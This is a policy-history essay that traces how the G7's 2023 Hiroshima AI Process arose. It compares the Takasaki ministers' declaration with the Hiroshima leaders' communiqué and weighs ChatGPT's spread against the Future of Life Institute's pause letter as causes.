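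The ministers also promised future G7 discussions on generative AI, including governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. There is no known account of who proposed this. One plausible explanation is that the promise made up for the lack of common standards, since negotiators who cannot agree on substance often agree to keep talking. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, gave a simpler reason after the meeting, that generative AI was developing so rapidly that it was urgent to discuss it.

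The letter's central proposal, a pause in AI development, had reached the Takasaki meeting, at least as something to reject. *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023), Atoll Times' version of the Reuters report, carries a quotation above the text that begins, "Pausing (AI development) is not the right response". The speaker went on to say that democracies had to set guardrails. The quotation doesn't show whether the letter helped produce the promise of talks, because someone who rejects a pause may still feel that the demand for one makes a government response more urgent.

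### How the leaders took up the ministers' promise

Kishida spent a good deal of time on AI before the summit. On 9 May he met six young business people and experts who worked with AI. One of them, Takahiro Anno, demonstrated a program that imitated Kishida's voice after two hours of training (Sim, 2023, *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, *Straits Times*, Singapore). Another guest, Fumiko Kudo, called for international rules that would help people put AI to practical use.

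Kishida used the occasion to announce a council of experts and officials on AI. Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) attributed the announcement to the arrival of ChatGPT, its fast-growing use, and concerns about privacy, copyright and false information. Kishida said that much depended on whether the government could keep up with the field.

The LDP's project team delivered its white paper to Kishida on the same day, according to a party news item. *AI web3 White Paper* (nishio, 2023), a set of personal notes, quotes the item. The team had asked for a "command tower" for AI policy, and the new council was much like one. Its chair was Matsuo, the professor who had given evidence to the team in February, and it first met on 11 May (Jiji Press, *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」*, 2023). People and ideas were thus moving from the party's work on ChatGPT into the prime minister's office. However,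 Kishida had already spoken about G7 rules in April, so the delivery of the final paper cannot have given him that idea, although the draft, public since 30 March, could have.

Kishida named the process on Monday 15 May, in an interview with Japanese media four days before the leaders met. Jiji Press reported, in a story carried by Arab News, that he was eager to reach agreement on drawing up international rules for generative AI and to launch a "Hiroshima AI Process". This is the earliest known public use of the name. Kishida had decided on the process beforehand and most likely cleared it with the other governments, so the leaders' order did not arise from their conversation in Hiroshima.

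At lunch on 19 May, the leaders agreed that their ministers would hold talks on generative AI and report by the end of the year, a more modest step than the rules Kishida had spoken of. According to The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year"*, the leaders also recognised a need to govern immersive technologies such as the metaverse, but set up a process only for generative AI. The ministers in Takasaki had promised to continue discussing immersive technologies.

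The change between 30 April and 15 May is the least documented step. In those two weeks, the ministers' plan for future discussions gained a name and Prime Minister Kishida's personal backing. No published paper or interview from that period explains who suggested this or why. One likely reason is Kishida's growing involvement in AI policy at home. Another is that Hiroshima was his constituency, and a process named after the city would be a lasting result of his summit.

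### The case for ChatGPT as the cause

On this explanation, the G7 acted because very many people had begun using generative AI and governments were reacting differently. Italy had banned ChatGPT for a month, and the EU was adding generative AI to a law it had begun drafting before ChatGPT existed. Japan was trying to bring ChatGPT into its ministries, and Sim counted at least six cabinet ministers who had spoken in favour of using it. Companies offered the same systems in all these countries, so the members had a practical reason to discuss their differences, whether or not they believed AI could become catastrophic.

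Japan had another interest in the outcome because it preferred light regulation. An unnamed government source told the *Asahi Shimbun* that Japan was a tortoise overtaking hares held up by regulation. If Europe's stricter approach became the international norm, Japan would lose that advantage. As the year's chair, it could try to steer the G7 towards rules it could accept.

The last part of the explanation is competition with China. *【1分解説】広島AIプロセスとは？* (白石, 2023), an explainer for a Japanese research institute, described the process as a G7 attempt to lead international rule-making while China and other countries rapidly developed generative AI. China's internet regulator had proposed measures by 20 April, including security assessments before companies released AI products. The LDP's team had also noted China's strict laws on data and networks. Kihara told his supporters that Japan would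 lead the discussion of AI rules through the process, although he did not name China as a rival.

The steps in this explanation have very different levels of support:

| Step | Documented or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompted the LDP to set up its AI team | Documented in the press | DIGITIMES; the team's draft also begins with ChatGPT |
| The team wanted Japan to use the summit for AI rules | Documented | The 自民党 draft of 30 March |
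| The government took that idea from the team | Inferred | Similar aims, and close contact between party and government |
| Tighter national rules on ChatGPT shaped the ministers' draft | Reported, without named sources | Asia News Network |
| The promise of talks on generative AI entered the text after mid-April | Inferred | The Yomiuri Shimbun did not mention it in its account of the draft |
| ChatGPT's spread made the ministers treat the subject as urgent | Documented for some of them | Public remarks by Matsumoto and Vestager |
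| Kishida planned the process before the leaders met | Documented | His interview of 15 May |
| He planned it because of ChatGPT's spread | Inferred | His speeches and announcements that month |
| The G7 wanted to set rules ahead of China | Inferred | An analyst's account, written after the summit |

Press coverage from the time also supports the explanation, though less strongly than it appears to, because reporters needed a familiar example to explain a dry declaration about standards and ChatGPT was the obvious one. In its report on the leaders' decision, The Japan Times (2023) wrote that tools like ChatGPT had taken the technology world by storm. Three weeks earlier, it had traced the pressure for rules to ChatGPT's public debut in November. Jiji Press, in Arab News (2023), connected the ministers' action plan with the risks of tools such as ChatGPT, and Kyodo's report in the South China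 Morning Post, *G7 agree to pursue ‘responsible AI’ amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use*, made a similar connection.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. ChatGPT had been available for over four months before any minister is known to have publicly linked it with a G7 meeting, and when Kono did so, the pause letter was less than two weeks old. The party's white paper partly answers this by showing that the idea was developing in February and March, but it does not cover the later decisions. The draft declaration, the promise of talks and the leaders' order all came after the letter, when the issue had clearly become more urgent.

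Several events in those weeks could explain the added urgency, and Italy's ban is the strongest candidate other than the letter. A G7 member had just cut off its residents' access to a popular product, and OpenAI had to offer the Italian regulator changes. For ministers responsible for digital markets, that was a more immediate problem than a proposal to stop training models. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* linked the draft's passage on consistent rules to members' tighter regulation of ChatGPT, and no comparable account links any passage to the letter.

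ChatGPT's popularity is also hard to separate from the fears of more advanced AI that it revived. 市川 (2023), an innovation researcher at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, wrote on 15 May in *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化* that systems like ChatGPT had set off a fourth AI boom, and that public anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) was growing again. A minister who felt that anxiety in April might have got it from the letter, from trying the chatbot, or both.

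The letter seems more likely to have influenced the European side than the Japanese. Japan's government spent April and May promoting ChatGPT, even though the letter had called for a halt. Overseas ministers, by contrast, arrived in Takasaki feeling that AI posed an imminent risk, and EU lawmakers had recently called for world leaders to hold a summit on controlling the technology. If the letter contributed to the promise of G7 talks, it may have done so through European politicians who were already writing an AI law.

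## What does the wording of the G7 texts show about where they came from?

The leaders' passage on generative AI is largely an edited copy of one that their ministers adopted three weeks earlier. The ministers' version is paragraph 47 of the G7 ministers' declaration (2023) from Takasaki, and the leaders' version is part of paragraph 38 of the G7 leaders' communiqué (2023) from Hiroshima. Each is three sentences long.

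| | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Generative AI is "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors" | The same words |
| Urgency | Take stock "in the near term" | "Immediately take stock" |
| Next step | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "We task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| Deadline | None | "By the end of this year" |
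| Topics | Governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, responsible use | The same five, in the same order |
| Role of the OECD | "Consider analysis on the impact of policy developments" | The same words |
| Role of GPAI | "Conduct relevant practical projects" | "Conduct practical projects" |
| Safety | "Continue promoting safety and trust as these technologies develop" | Nothing equivalent in the three sentences |

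### How the leaders' text descends from the ministers'

Two groups of officials writing separately about generative AI would be unlikely to both ask the OECD to "consider analysis on the impact of policy developments", a rather odd phrase, or to put all five topics in the same order. They could more easily have both thought of copyright and disinformation, which were in the news that spring.

The leaders' text keeps a phrase from the ministers' earlier text that doesn't fit its new wording. The ministers began with "generative AI technologies" and ended with how to use "these technologies" responsibly. The leaders' drafters changed the opening to the singular "generative AI, which is" but kept "these technologies" at the end, where it no longer has a plural noun nearby to refer to. The ministers' list had also mixed a noun ("governance") with verbs such as "promote" and "address", and the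 drafters made it consistent by turning the verbs into nouns.

The leaders copied more than the ministers' text on generative AI. Their sentence on interoperability repeats the ministers' almost word for word, dropping only the adjective "like-minded". They also welcomed the ministers' action plan by name. The process was meant to work this way, since the ministers had closed their declaration by encouraging the leaders to take note of their discussions.

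Alternatively, Japanese officials may have written both passages from a single working draft, with the leaders' version in mind from the start. This is quite possible, since Kishida had confirmed ten days before the Takasaki declaration that the leaders would discuss generative AI. The wording would then have come from the presidency's officials rather than the ministers' meeting itself, but still from within the G7's own preparations.

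The copying also narrows down when an outside event could have influenced the list of topics. The list was complete by 30 April, so nothing that happened in May can explain it. The five topics stayed the same after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, which took place in the week of the communiqué. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported the two together, so readers could easily have taken one as a response to the other.

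The leaders copied their wording from the ministers' text, but this doesn't show where the ministers got it. The pause letter remains a possible influence, because it had been public for a month when the ministers adopted their text.

### What changed in three weeks

The leaders added urgency, an instruction, a name and a deadline. If public alarm about AI affected the text after Takasaki, we would expect to see its effect in these additions.

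The English wording became more urgent, changing from "in the near term" to "immediately", and English was the original language of the communiqué. This change looks like the clearest sign of alarm, but Japanese officials seem to have thought it minor. When the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which ran the talks, summarised both texts on one slide in December 2023, it used the same word for both phrases, *sakkyū ni* (早急に), "promptly". The government's provisional translation of the communiqué, in the Cabinet Office compilation, does use a stronger word, *tadachi ni* (直ちに), "at once".

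Some of the urgency was already present in April. A one-page summary of the ministers' declaration from Japan's Cabinet Office, *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, includes comments from the host, communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto, at the closing press conference. He said that the ministers had agreed to promptly set up a place for G7 talks on generative AI, and that the G7 should speed up its discussions. The declaration itself only plans to hold the talks in future, with no such urgent wording. The leaders' version is closer to Matsumoto's description.

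The order to ministers is less remarkable in context, because leaders use communiqués to give ministers orders. In paragraph 38 alone, they also told ministers to consider collective approaches to immersive technologies such as the metaverse and to find ways to promote digital trade. The ministers in Takasaki had only planned discussions on generative AI and promised to continue discussing the metaverse. No group of famous scientists had called for a halt to work on the metaverse, but the leaders in Hiroshima gave orders on both subjects.

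The name "Hiroshima AI Process" also has an ordinary explanation, since the G7 evidently made a habit that year of putting the host city's name on what the summit produced. The same communiqué contains a "Hiroshima Action Statement" on food security and a "Hiroshima Vision" for access to medical supplies such as vaccines.

The leaders set a year-end deadline for the work on generative AI but none for the metaverse or digital trade, so they were treating generative AI as more pressing. But elsewhere in the communiqué, they also wanted an ambitious outcome by the end of 2023 from the World Trade Organization's negotiations on electronic commerce. A country whose presidency ends in December has its own reason to want results by then. The wording therefore doesn't show whether the AI deadline came from public alarm or the calendar.

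Paragraph 38 of the leaders' text also leaves out the ministers' promise to keep "promoting safety and trust" as generative AI developed, and their recognition of AI's "potential for significant impacts on society". The paragraph does mention safety, as one of a list of shared values and as something technology companies should prioritise, but not in the sentences about generative AI. If the leaders had come to share the letter's fears during May, their text would probably contain more about danger than the ministers' did, but it contains less. Part of the reason is surely length, since the drafters had to fit ten paragraphs on AI into part of one.

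Other edits concern a dispute unrelated to the letter. The ministers had wanted technical standards to be developed through "private sector-led" processes. The leaders deleted those words and added that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, which was preparing a binding law. It is not known who asked for them, but they suggest that negotiators were still arguing in May about how far governments should regulate, and that they thought this issue was worth changing the text over.

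Finally, the ministers had written of disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation", but the leaders put foreign manipulation first and made disinformation a part of it. An item that could cover false content from any source now mainly concerned hostile states.

In the opening of paragraph 38, the leaders said that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". This resembles the letter's harsher complaint that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed, so it could be cited as evidence of the letter's influence. But the leaders were also talking about the metaverse and quantum technology, and politicians have long complained that rules lag behind technology. In the communiqué's preamble, which lists their main commitments, the leaders also promised international discussions on AI governance and interoperability. Japan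 had planned that theme before the letter, and the preamble's line on AI doesn't mention generative AI.

### The pause letter beside the G7 texts

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's letter with the AI passages of both G7 texts, the ministers' action plan and the communiqué's section on labour. "Partly present" means the G7 covered the subject only in general terms, or without connecting it to generative AI.

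| Fear or request in the letter | In the G7 texts | Closest G7 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Absent | The ministers wanted "an open and enabling environment for AI development" |
| Stronger AI governance in general | Present | "Governance" is the first of the five topics |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | Absent | Members may use different policy instruments |
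| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Absent | Policy should be "risk-based", with no threshold for capability |
| Provenance and watermarking | Partly present | "Transparency" could cover them, but neither text names them |
| Auditing and certification | Partly present | Subjects for a workshop in the ministers' action plan |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Absent | The leaders listed "accountability" as a shared value |
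| Public funding for safety research | Absent | OECD analysis and GPAI projects, with no mention of funding |
| Propaganda and untruth | Present | Disinformation and foreign information manipulation |
| Automation of jobs | Partly present | Retraining for "digital and green transformations", with no mention of AI |
| Loss of control to nonhuman minds | Absent | None |

The G7 texts contain two of the eleven items in full and three in part. The six missing items include the letter's main request and its most distinctive warning. Almost anyone writing about AI policy in 2023 would have mentioned most of what the letter and the G7 texts share.

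The items in common also have older sources within the G7, and disinformation is the best example. In Takasaki the ministers discussed it at length under internet governance, well before they got to AI. They promised to collect existing methods of dealing with it and present them at a UN forum in Kyoto that year. They also supported a resolution on disinformation that Ukraine had led through the UN Human Rights Council in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. So the G7 was already worried about disinformation because of Russia's war, and only had to add AI as a new way of producing it. The letter, by contrast, asked whether we should "let machines flood our information channels", which is a worry more about the machines themselves than about any foreign government.

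Auditing has a similar history. The G7 ministers' action plan lists it among the tools meant to help companies operate under several countries' rules, a purpose Habuka had described before the Takasaki meeting. The letter's proposal gave auditors the much more demanding job of making sure that powerful systems were safe beyond reasonable doubt.

Some of the vocabulary shared by the letter and the G7 texts probably comes from the OECD AI Principles. The letter's signatories wanted AI systems to be "transparent" and "trustworthy", and both words appear throughout the G7 texts. But the letter cites the OECD principles, and the ministers explicitly based their commitment to trustworthy AI on them, so the shared words are poor evidence that the letter influenced the G7.

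Checking the G7's five topics against the letter gives much the same result. The letter covers governance and disinformation, and it includes transparency as a quality that AI systems should have. It has no guidance on using existing systems responsibly and doesn't mention copyright. The institute's newsletter did raise intellectual property, so the institute can't be entirely ruled out as a source for that topic. A more obvious source was the dispute over AI companies' use of creative work, which ministers could have known about without the letter. Gulf Today described artists and writers in legal battles with AI companies, which they accused of scraping their work without permission.

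After the summit, Habuka analyzed the two G7 texts in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. He concluded that the G7 was more concerned about AI producing and spreading harmful content than about AI's inherent risks, such as a lack of predictability or explainability. Both of these examples were central complaints in the letter, whose signatories wrote that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems that labs were building. Habuka did not compare the texts to the letter, so his reading is independent evidence that the G7 paid less attention to the problems that most worried the signatories.

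### How much the silence proves

The missing words in the table are weaker evidence that the letter had no influence than copied words would be that it had some. Two texts are unlikely to share a long and peculiar phrase without copying, but a phrase can be missing from a diplomatic text for many reasons, most of them mundane.

Any member can object to an alarming or controversial phrase, and passages do get cut from drafts. A draft of the Takasaki declaration included a passage on common standards for assessing AI models that the final version left out. Even if one minister had proposed a sentence about losing control of AI, the published declaration might be the same.

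The declaration also does not mention a pause, although someone in Takasaki reportedly said that a pause was not the right response.

If we ruled out every cause the G7 texts don't mention, we would rule out some that almost certainly mattered. Neither text mentions ChatGPT, OpenAI or Italy's ban, although talk of ChatGPT dominated the Takasaki meeting. Governments rarely name a company's product in a joint statement, and they are even less likely to name a campaign that had just asked them to impose a moratorium. The letter's absence from the texts is therefore weak evidence against its influence.

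The way each side defined its subject is better evidence, because it relies on words the texts contain. The G7 wrote about "generative AI", a category based on what a system produces, and gave its growing prominence across countries and sectors as the reason for acting. The letter never uses the term. Its signatories wrote about systems more powerful than GPT-4, a category based on capability, and no lab had released such a system in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published two days after the letter became public, explained that the pause would not cover the use of systems already on the market, which were the systems the G7 was concerned with.

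So the G7 and the signatories were concerned with different things, and the G7's description fits the explanation based on ChatGPT's spread much better. If negotiators had only toned down the letter, their text would still have been about the most capable systems, perhaps promising to study or monitor them. Language about such systems did appear later, in the G7 ministers' September statement (2023), which covered "advanced" AI systems with a focus on generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products like ChatGPT run. Diplomatic caution does not easily explain the absence of this language in April and May if the same governments could agree to it by September.

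We cannot tell from the wording whether the letter made officials hurry, including those who rejected its proposals. That kind of influence would add a word like "immediately" or a deadline for results without changing the list of topics. The leaders' text contains both, and the ministers' text doesn't account for either. A dated draft showing when the deadline was added, and at whose request, would be better evidence than further comparison of the finished documents.

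## Did anyone involved say that the warnings mattered?

No G7 leader, minister or negotiator is known to have credited the pause letter with prompting the Hiroshima AI Process. The closest known example is from April 2023, when 12 members of the European Parliament cited the letter and asked for a world summit on AI. Japanese officials and politicians have since explained the origin of the process many times, mostly crediting ChatGPT, the G7 leaders or their own earlier work.

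A relevant remark may still turn up, most likely in the debates of the Diet (Japan's parliament) or in the full transcripts of ministers' press conferences from spring 2023.

### The best case for the letter

The pause letter could have influenced the G7 even if nobody there agreed with it. In Reuters' *EU lawmakers urges summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said a key goal of the letter was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He thought many people had wanted to discuss these things but kept quiet for fear of looking like "paranoid Luddites". If he was right, the letter's main effect was to make AI regulation a respectable subject for politicians, so we shouldn't expect to find its proposals in the G7's texts.

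Tegmark had a strong incentive to present the letter as a success, but others noticed a similar effect. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and new technology, wrote in its newsletter of 6 April 2023 that the letter had "ignited a public discussion" about how AI should develop and who should regulate it.

The dates are also consistent with the letter having had an influence. The first known remark by a Japanese minister linking ChatGPT with a G7 meeting came 12 days after the letter was published, and the ministers' promise of talks on generative AI was probably added to their draft in the second half of April. By the end of that month, the idea of a pause was well enough known that someone in Takasaki argued against it.

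The best evidence that the letter moved politicians is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which the 12 members released on 17 April. All of them were working on the EU's AI Act. They came from five political groups and included the two members jointly responsible for steering the act through Parliament. They wrote that they had taken note of the institute's letter and shared some of its concerns, though they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They nevertheless agreed with what they called its core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI required "significant political attention". (Reuters quoted the phrase as "significant political action", which sounds like a firmer commitment.)

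The members promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They also called on European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on AI. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials, was to agree on a preliminary agenda at its next meeting.

The letter had a plausible route to the G7, because within three weeks of its publication it had featured in a formal request to people who would soon discuss AI there. Von der Leyen and Biden both took part in the Hiroshima summit five weeks after the request. Margrethe Vestager, one of the chairs of the Trade and Technology Council, represented the Commission in Takasaki.

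Neither von der Leyen nor Biden is known to have replied to the request, and von der Leyen's spokesperson did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. The members had also asked for something rather different from the Hiroshima AI Process. They wanted the EU and the United States to convene a summit to agree on principles for "very powerful" AI, and they did not mention the G7. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was closer to their request.

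The members wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its fast improvement over the past year, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They mentioned the letter only after this, and did not say that it had first moved them. Even on the most favourable testimony, the letter was a second influence on people whom the new systems had already worried. A week before they wrote, Taro Kono, Japan's digital minister, had also asked for a G7 message on AI technologies including ChatGPT.

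The institute had influence in Brussels before the letter. In a working paper of 15 May 2023, Ichikawa (市川) credited it and other nonprofits with the proposals that brought "general-purpose AI" into the draft AI Act before ChatGPT came out. He wrote that its policy work was aimed at the United States, Europe and the United Nations. If the letter reached the people drafting G7 texts, it probably did so through Brussels or Washington rather than Tokyo.

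### What people said in Japan before the summit

The most detailed public record of what Prime Minister Kishida heard about AI before the summit is the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's first meeting, on 11 May. Eight outside experts spoke to him and members of his government at the meeting, which lasted about 40 minutes. The minutes summarise the experts' remarks without naming the speakers, and the pause letter does not appear in them. The experts talked mostly about computing power, Japanese language models, false content, the position of creative workers, and whether laws or guidelines would work better.

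One expert reported hearing stricter proposals abroad two weeks earlier, at a World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI. Some participants there had argued that developers should release a system only after something like the approval procedure for medicines. So the prime minister's advisers did not need the letter to hear calls for tight control of AI, because they were hearing them from people they met at conferences. Those people may have been reacting to the letter themselves.

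Several ministers submitted written statements. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, feared that Japanese industries would become less competitive and that sensitive technical information would leak. Kono mentioned errors, bias and harm to democracy, and the minister for cybersecurity mentioned more sophisticated cyberattacks. None of them raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI.

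Kishida came close to stating a motive when he closed the meeting. He said that every country was looking for its own balance between promoting and regulating AI. Because AI was a global problem, he said, Japan had to lead as G7 chair in building a common understanding and making rules. Four days later he announced the name of the Hiroshima AI Process. His reasoning fits the explanation that ChatGPT and national reactions to it prompted the process, but he might well have given the same reason in public even if alarm about AI had also influenced him.

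The letter's absence from the minutes means more than its absence from the G7 texts, because experts at a domestic meeting had no diplomatic reason to avoid mentioning it, and they freely discussed ChatGPT. But the minutes are a summary, and much of the meeting was about how Japan could build an AI industry.

The AI Strategy Team's minutes from 24 April don't mention the letter either, but they give only a line or two to each item, so the omission proves almost nothing. They do show that Yoichi Iida, the MIC official who would chair the Hiroshima AI Process working group, attended to present the ministry's G7 plans. The Liberal Democratic Party's summary of its white paper is dated 13 April, two weeks after the letter came out. Like the March draft, it opens by giving the "shock" of ChatGPT and Western rule-making as the reasons for a new strategy. A summary would normally follow the document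 it summarises, but the party evidently didn't think the letter required a new introduction.

Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at Toyo University in Tokyo, wrote *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* to advise the leaders before they met. He began with Japan's 2016 proposal for AI guidelines and the OECD and G20 principles that followed, then wrote that the rapid rise of systems such as ChatGPT had changed the situation significantly. Japanese officials later explained the process in much the same way, so they didn't invent this account after the summit.

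Japanese specialists knew about the letter. 市川 analysed it at length in a working paper that appeared five days before the leaders' communiqué, and attached a Japanese translation. He thought the institute and OpenAI had both greatly influenced the growth of public interest in systems like ChatGPT. This is the strongest statement in the letter's favour by a Japanese observer at the time, although it concerns public interest and not the G7. He was less impressed by the debate over the pause, and thought most people who reacted to the proposal were arguing from their own interests.

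### How the press connected the letter with the summit

Some reporters mentioned the letter and the summit in the same article, but there is no known report that the letter caused the leaders' order. Jack Aldane, for example, mentioned both in *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*, which Global Government Forum published the week after the summit. He began with the leaders' decision and explained that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had made generative AI mainstream. He mentioned the letter near the end, after quoting a US defence official who was "scared to death" of unregulated generative AI.

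Aldane wrote that "similar fears" had driven the institute to publish its letter. By this account, the letter also resulted from the anxiety about AI, as we would expect if the new systems led to both the letter and the G7's response. But the article isn't a very reliable source. Aldane also wrote that the EU had passed its AI Act in March 2023, when the European Parliament was still working on its draft.

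He also quoted John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who responded to the letter's proposed pause by saying, "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?", meaning potential adversaries abroad. Sherman had no known part in the G7 talks, but his remark shows that a government could take the letter seriously enough to answer it and still draw the opposite conclusion.

News agencies gave more ordinary reasons for the leaders' decision. AFP's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023), sent from Hiroshima on the day of the communiqué, mentioned the "delight, alarm and legal battles" over tools that produce text, images and music. The "alarm" could include the letter's warnings, but the legal battles were about copying creative work without permission.

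### Could the signatories have used private channels?

Sam Altman met Kishida seven weeks before the publication of the extinction statement, which Altman signed. He and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed, met Biden in May. If either of them privately gave a leader the same warning, it could have reached the G7 before the leaders' order, so the statement's later publication would not rule out its signatories' influence on that order.

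The known accounts of Altman's Tokyo meeting with Kishida, from the government's spokesman and an aide to Kishida, don't support the idea that the warnings mattered. Shortly before the meeting, reporters asked the spokesman about Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and he replied that Japan was aware of other countries' actions, according to *Japan Considers Government Adoption of ChatGPT-Like AI Technology, Wants Privacy Concerns Resolved* (2023), a news report that survives as a repost on a blog. Altman also had a commercial reason to be reassuring, because he was thinking of opening an office in Japan.

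The argument from private channels has a more basic problem. If Altman did frighten Kishida in April, that would show Altman's influence rather than the warnings', since he got the meeting because his company had made ChatGPT. Counting everything a signatory said to a politician as an effect of the warnings would make it nearly impossible to find evidence against their influence. It would also attribute to the warnings much of what the rival explanation says had other causes. The possibility of private conversations is still a reason to keep an open mind about what the leaders had heard by 20 May. The government's notes of the April meeting, or a detailed recollection by Kishida or Altman, could show whether extinction came up.

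Iida's slides from 2024 list Altman as an online participant in an event Japan held that year to promote the process, but by then the G7 had already agreed its code of conduct.

### How officials and politicians have told the story since

Iida is the best-placed witness to the working-level talks. CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), an event notice, says that the G7 digital working group he led "drove the launch" of the process at the summit. The Japanese government helped to fund the event. By this account, the initiative came from officials.

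Iida had earlier emphasised the leaders' role. On 28 June 2023 he attended a meeting of expert panels at MIC (総務省 in Japanese), where some members complained that the discussion concentrated too much on ChatGPT and generative AI. According to the summary minutes, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), he agreed that generative AI was only one kind of AI, but said the group had to concentrate on it because the "homework" the leaders had handed down was a common G7 position on generative AI.

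His answer is useful because he gave it a few weeks into the work, while explaining a practical constraint to specialists rather than promoting the process abroad. It explains what his group did after 20 May, but not why the leaders chose the subject. The two versions also conflict less than they seem to, because the leaders had copied most of their passage on generative AI from the ministers' declaration. Iida's group had therefore probably helped to write the instructions that the leaders gave it.

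At the same meeting, panel member Yamakawa raised the risk that somebody abroad might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked whether any international discussion covered it. Takamura, an MIC official, replied that he first wanted to finish something they could publish, without worrying too much about the distant future. So the ministry running the G7's talks knew about the kind of danger the letter's signatories feared, and put it off.

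Later accounts are more polished. MIC describes the process's origin on its website, in *Hiroshima AI Process*. Iida did so in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024) and again, with his colleague Yukio Teramura, in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025). Prime ministers Ishiba and Takaichi described it in messages to the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. Ishiba's message is in *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA* (2025), and Takaichi's is in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The ruling Liberal Democratic Party gave its version in the opening chapter of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026).

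| Account | Origin given | Not mentioned | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC (undated) | The spread of generative AI and the leaders' direction | The Takasaki meeting, the work since 2016, the warnings | The ministry ran the talks |
| Iida, 2024 | G7, G20 and OECD work from 2016 | Its slide on the history of AI principles ends in 2022, before the warnings | He chaired some of the meetings on the slide |
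| Teramura and Iida, 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two G7 meetings, with a separate timeline from 2016 | Italy's ban, the warnings | Both represent the ministry, and Iida chaired the talks |
| Ishiba, 2025 | Japan's G7 presidency | ChatGPT, the work since 2016, the warnings | He wanted support for the process and for a planned AI law |
| Takaichi, 2026 | Her own proposal in 2016, then Japan's initiative in 2023 | ChatGPT, Kishida, the warnings | She made the 2016 proposal as communications minister |
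| Liberal Democratic Party, 2026 | The party's white papers | The ministries' earlier work, the warnings | It wanted to show that its proposals become policy |

A 2024 article in a Government of Japan magazine comes closest to mentioning the warnings. It places the launch "amid the growing global debate" over advanced AI, and the letter was part of that debate. The phrase is broader than the explanations in the table, but it is too vague to count as testimony that the letter mattered.

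Most of these authors were promoting something, and most credited their own side, so an omission from their accounts is weak evidence that something didn't matter. MIC's website history, for example, leaves out the Takasaki meeting, even though MIC hosted it and the leaders reused the ministers' text. Junji Suzuki, the communications minister by October 2023, did mention Takasaki in a speech at a UN forum in Kyoto that month, according to Digital Watch's *Opening Session*, a machine-generated summary of the speeches.

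The Liberal Democratic Party's account is the easiest to check. Its March 2023 draft recommended using the G7 summit to take part in making AI rules, but did not propose a separate process. The party can fairly claim to have wanted action at the G7 early on, but not to have designed the Hiroshima AI Process. The 2026 chapter leaves out the warnings. A general reluctance to discuss AGI doesn't explain the omission, because the chapter quotes Shane Legg, whom the party credits with coining the term.

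The 2025 slides deserve more weight than the rest. In them, Teramura and Iida listed four events under the heading "How it started": the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Takasaki meeting and the Hiroshima summit. They left out the pause letter, which was published between GPT-4's release and the Takasaki meeting.

Iida's career gave him a reason to emphasise continuity. According to his biography from the conference Asia Tech x Singapore, he chaired G7 working-group meetings in 2016, the G20's digital task force in 2019 and both of the relevant G7 groups in 2023. He had little to gain from starting the story with an American company's product, so he is more believable when he does. His omission of the letter is weaker evidence, because an official seeking foreign support for the process would have good reason not to associate it with a campaign to halt AI training, whatever he privately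 thought of the campaign's influence.

### A scholar's explanation

Tagui Ichikawa (the 市川 of the 2023 working paper) gives the fullest explanation of why the warnings might have mattered less in Japan than elsewhere. In *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a CSIS paper, he distinguishes the social risks of AI already in use from anxiety about a future AGI that might threaten humanity's survival. He argues that Japan does not share the West's anxiety about AGI, and attributes the difference to religion and to popular culture, in which robots are more often friends than threats. ChatGPT did, however, make people in Japan interested in AI's risks.

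He also suggests why Japan would want a G7 process even without that anxiety. Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or spread its own rules internationally as the EU does, so it has concentrated on getting countries with different rules to agree on common principles. Ichikawa saw a similar motive in February 2024, when a team in the ruling party proposed reporting duties for companies with advanced AI. He thought the team was more concerned with avoiding criticism that Japan's laws were inadequate if advanced AI caused problems around the world than with reducing risks within Japan.

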